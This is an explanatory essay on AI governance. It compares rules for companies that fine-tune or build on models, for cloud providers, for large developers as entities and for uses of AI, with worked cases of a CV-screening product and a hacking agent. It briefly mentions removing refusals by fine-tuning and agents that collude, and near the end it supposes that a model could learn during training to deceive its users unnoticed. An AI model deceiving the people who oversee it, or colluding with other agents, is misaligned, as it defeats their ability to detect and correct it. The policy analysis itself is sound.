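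Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both model developers and downstream companies. Any regulation of developers should then require them to limit the risks from modified models. Governments should meanwhile monitor harm from those models, and regulate some downstream companies if enough harm occurs despite the other measures.

This last step depends on evidence that hardly anyone collects. Verifiable cases of harm from modified models are scarce, partly because news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model. A simple duty to register would help fill this gap, which is a good argument for introducing it earlier.

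### Which companies the rules would cover

For the last step, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to identify the few downstream companies that need regulating:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the company has no duties.
2. Has the company significantly altered the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it is covered.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe the risk could now be unacceptable? Signs include a warning from the developer, much better performance on tasks in a high-risk field, or the use of a lot of computing power.

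A covered company would have to register, describe its changes and their purpose, and show that the risk is acceptable or that it has taken effective measures, such as restricting who can use the model.

The computing threshold might start at a tenth of the level at which an original model becomes regulated. If that level were 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, about 37,000 times what the CV-screening company needed for its fine-tuning in the earlier calculation. Removing a model's refusals can take as little computing as that fine-tuning.

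With the second question, the rules would probably cover a company that removes a model's refusals on purpose. They would not cover one that weakens refusals by accident and never checks, so a company could avoid the rules by not testing. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring whoever hosts the fine-tuning to run a short refusal test afterwards and send the customer the result.

Other criteria have similar problems. The number of employees is easy to count but indicates little about risk. An increase in capability indicates much more, but nobody can measure it until after the model is modified.

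### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft, chemicals and food

Williams and colleagues also look at industries in which one company changes or uses another's product. The maker of a generic drug has to show US regulators that the drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones. A company that fine-tunes a model could similarly show that it still meets the original model's safety benchmarks.

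The comparison with generic drugs is weaker when a model is fine-tuned to do something new, since a generic should do the same as the original. A fine-tuned model's behaviour is also harder to reproduce, as the experiments described earlier showed.

Aircraft certification is a closer parallel to application-level assessment. A company adding new wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the wingtips and their effect on the whole aircraft. The CV-screening company likewise has to test the model, text extractor and scoring prompt together. But no authority certifies most models, so there is usually no certificate to supplement. Aviation regulators can also identify minor changes by their effect on weight, balance or structural strength, while a small change to a model's training data can have a large effect on its refusals.

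EU rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives require suppliers to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. A developer could do the same before letting a customer fine-tune a powerful model. The check is less useful for open weights because a model file, unlike a chemical, can be reused indefinitely. An unusually large order is also a more reliable warning sign for chemicals than for fine-tuning, since a dangerous modification may need very little data.

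In the United States, makers of food additives must give food producers adequate directions for use, such as a maximum concentration. Model developers could specify safe limits for modification, but they have no reliable measure equivalent to concentration. For example, limiting fine-tuning to 1,000 training examples would not ensure that a model kept refusing harmful requests.

EU food companies must also know who supplied each product and whom they supplied. A similar rule would work well for identifiable AI companies, which could record the original model and their changes to it. It would work less well for downloaded models, because nobody can recall every copy the way a supplier can recall contaminated food, and an anonymous person who alters a model is unlikely to keep records for a regulator.

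### Systems, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues consider a wider set of targets, because tools and extra computing power can make an application more capable than the model its developer tested.

| What to govern | Risk it could reach | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Tools and scaffolding that greatly increase a model's abilities | A way to find the few relevant companies, and detailed information from model developers |
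| Companies | Weak decisions about releases, such as allowing much longer reasoning without a new review | Risk staff with real authority, reporting channels and possibly registration |
| Agents | Agents that fail to coordinate, work against each other or collude | Tests with several agents, limits on access, agent IDs and shared protocols |
| Cloud services | Misuse that requires a lot of computing power | Customer checks, monitoring that protects privacy and cooperation between cloud companies |
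| Societal resilience | Harm that the other measures fail to prevent | Investment in defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA |

Cloud monitoring is the least developed of these. A cloud company could look for unusual amounts of computing or scan selected activity for signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Goemans and colleagues think combining these signals is the most promising approach. A spike in computing along with suspicious content might justify checking specific logs, unless the activity fits the known purpose of a verified customer. Customers who rent hardware and run their own models are harder to monitor, and the technology for doing so without exposing their data may not be ready. It is also unclear whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

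Critics could object that these five measures are premature and would produce a patchwork of overlapping duties. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments should prepare them before rules on models have demonstrably failed. This argument supports research and pilot projects, but it is not enough to justify making all five measures compulsory.

### The case for regulating large developers as companies

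*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes special rules for any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It estimates that five to ten US companies build frontier systems.

The best argument for placing rules on AI developers is that some of the most serious risks do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety tests, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews those tests. Proponents compare AI developers to banks, where one failed process can suddenly make a safe product risky.

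A threshold based on a model's training can also become outdated quickly. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had just introduced o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

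A rule based on spending also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The company could report regularly on dangerous capabilities it found in anything it was training, storing or using. It might try to escape the rule by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but company and banking law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

The main weakness of a rule that covers only the biggest spenders is that smaller companies can also build dangerous models. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, the rule would miss many of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating them.

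### The case for regulating uses

*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) argues that regulation should concentrate on what AI systems do in the world, because no pre-release test can cover every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. The law mainly deals with people's capacity for crime by punishing criminal acts and assigning liability for harm. Stoica accepts pre-release testing as a baseline, but also wants continuous independent assessment and duties that grow with a system's impact and autonomy.

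Stoica also proposes legal protection for companies that monitor their products in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. That would reduce the risk, described earlier, that companies avoid bias tests because the results could be used to sue them. Stoica co-founded Databricks and other technology companies, so he has a business interest in how governments regulate AI. The comparison with people also has limits, because an AI system, unlike a criminal, can be copied 10,000 times overnight.

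In the UK, AI minister Narayan (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that authorities should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems where people use them. An authority that already understands banking or employment can judge a mistake in context, whatever the size of the model. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also advised Congress to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Most US state AI bills do not address how companies build AI systems, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*.

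The objection to point-of-use rules is that they usually take effect late. In evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan acknowledged that UK regulators mostly check compliance after release, although the government's AI Security Institute tests some models earlier. He also conceded that some chatbots might fall outside the UK's online safety law. In a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a member of the House of Lords asked the government to consider regulating development too.

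Resources are another problem. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities for AI, and regulators told Parliament in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports.

Use-based rules can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill under which an employer might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, but they say the bill exempts small businesses that use AI, so the example fits a larger employer better. It shows why such rules need careful definitions, and the EU avoids part of the problem by distinguishing between ranking applicants and making CVs searchable.

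### The CV-screening product

Special rules for frontier developers would do little for a wrongly rejected applicant. The software company falls far below the $1 billion threshold, which is not meant to address risks like unfair rankings. The three questions from Williams and colleagues would probably exclude the company too, unless it had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards.

Rules on hiring fit much better, because the harm depends on the software's score, the employer's cut-off and the recruiter's review. But they should cover the software company as well as the employer. Suppose a regulator can carry out 20 inspections a year and each software company supplies 500 employers. Inspecting 20 software companies would cover products used by 10,000 employers, whereas inspecting only employers would reach 20 of them. The regulator would still have to visit some employers to see whether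 recruiters read the rejected CVs.

The model developer should have narrower duties here, such as giving notice of changes and responding to reports of bias. Even if every employer met its limit, some qualified applicants could be rejected by all of them. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 4% of the same pool of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, almost nobody loses all ten interviews. If all ten products run on the same model and make exactly the same errors, 4% of the applicants lose all ten. Goemans and colleagues call this dependence on one or a few models monoculture. An employment regulator could look for it by comparing results across companies, which no single employer can do.

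### A cyber agent built on an API model

Suppose a company with 12 employees builds an agent that looks for security flaws in its customers' networks. The underlying model can break into five of 100 test networks on its own, but the agent can break into 40. A criminal opens an account under a false name and uses the agent to attack a hospital.

Someone could hack a hospital using an agent that a small company built on a large developer's model. A rule about use would add little because hacking is already illegal, and prosecution would come too late for the hospital's patients. A rule for large developers would cover the company that trained the model but not the one that built the agent. The developer can vet the small company and cut off its access, but it did not build the agent's scaffolding, and each request may look like ordinary security work.

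This is the strongest case for regulating a downstream company directly. Williams and colleagues count scaffolding as a modification, and their third question is meant to identify improvements like the jump from five networks to 40. The company would have to register and show, for example, that it verifies its customers and lets them test only networks they control. Goemans and colleagues also think the builder of such a system is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility.

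The developer should still have to vet the company and report serious warning signs, because it may be the first to notice them. The White House recommends preventing states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. That would protect developers from blame for crimes they could not prevent, but if it also protected careless developers, they would have less reason to check. Cloud monitoring would be of limited help, because legitimate security testing can also use a lot of computing power.

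Companies like this one are still difficult to find. A regulator can review them individually if there are 30, but if there are 3,000 it will need a clear test for deciding which agents to examine first.

### An altered open-weight model with no supplier

If somebody downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and publishes the result anonymously, there is no company to register and no account to close. A regulator can still impose rules on the original developer, but only a duty that applies before release is likely to help much. Such a duty could require the developer to remove the safeguards itself, test what the model can then do, and withhold the weights if the danger is too great.

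After a model is released, the remaining targets for rules are the websites that host its file, the cloud companies that run it and the people who use it. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosting sites to future research. Criminal law can reach some users and distributors. For example, Narayan's answer mentions planned offences for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Such offences suit tools with one plainly criminal purpose better than a general model that can also write malware.

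Here societal resilience matters most. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one whichever model the buyer used, and a hospital that repairs a security flaw is protected from every agent that would exploit that flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour large investments in resilience if dangerous models become widespread, including the use of frontier models for defence. They say strict limits on owning powerful models are conceivable in that situation, but warn that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

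Resilience is less useful against discrimination. Nobody can fix an applicant's CV so that a biased hiring product treats it fairly, and applicants should not have to hide an illness to get an interview.

### Where the authors still disagree

Williams and colleagues would use computing power as one of several warning signs, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to become an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. This disagreement matters less for the cyber agent, because a regulator can compare the agent's performance with that of the underlying model.

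Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating companies should be the main basis of frontier AI regulation. Goemans and colleagues also see it as a foundation, but one that needs other measures because it works poorly for open-weight models and can turn into paperwork. They add that licensing could protect established companies from competition.

Stoica disagrees with Ball and Ramakrishnan partly about where danger begins. Stoica wants oversight to focus on how systems behave in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a model could learn to deceive people during training, and that its users would have little chance of noticing. If so, a bank or hospital regulator would be looking in the wrong place. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan described the evidence for such deception as preliminary and contested.

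Finally, they disagree about when to act. Williams and colleagues would wait for evidence of harm before regulating downstream companies, whereas Goemans and colleagues want governments to prepare earlier. Waiting is easier to defend for a writing assistant whose mistakes people can see and correct than for the cyber agent, where the evidence that justifies a rule could be an attack that shuts down a hospital.
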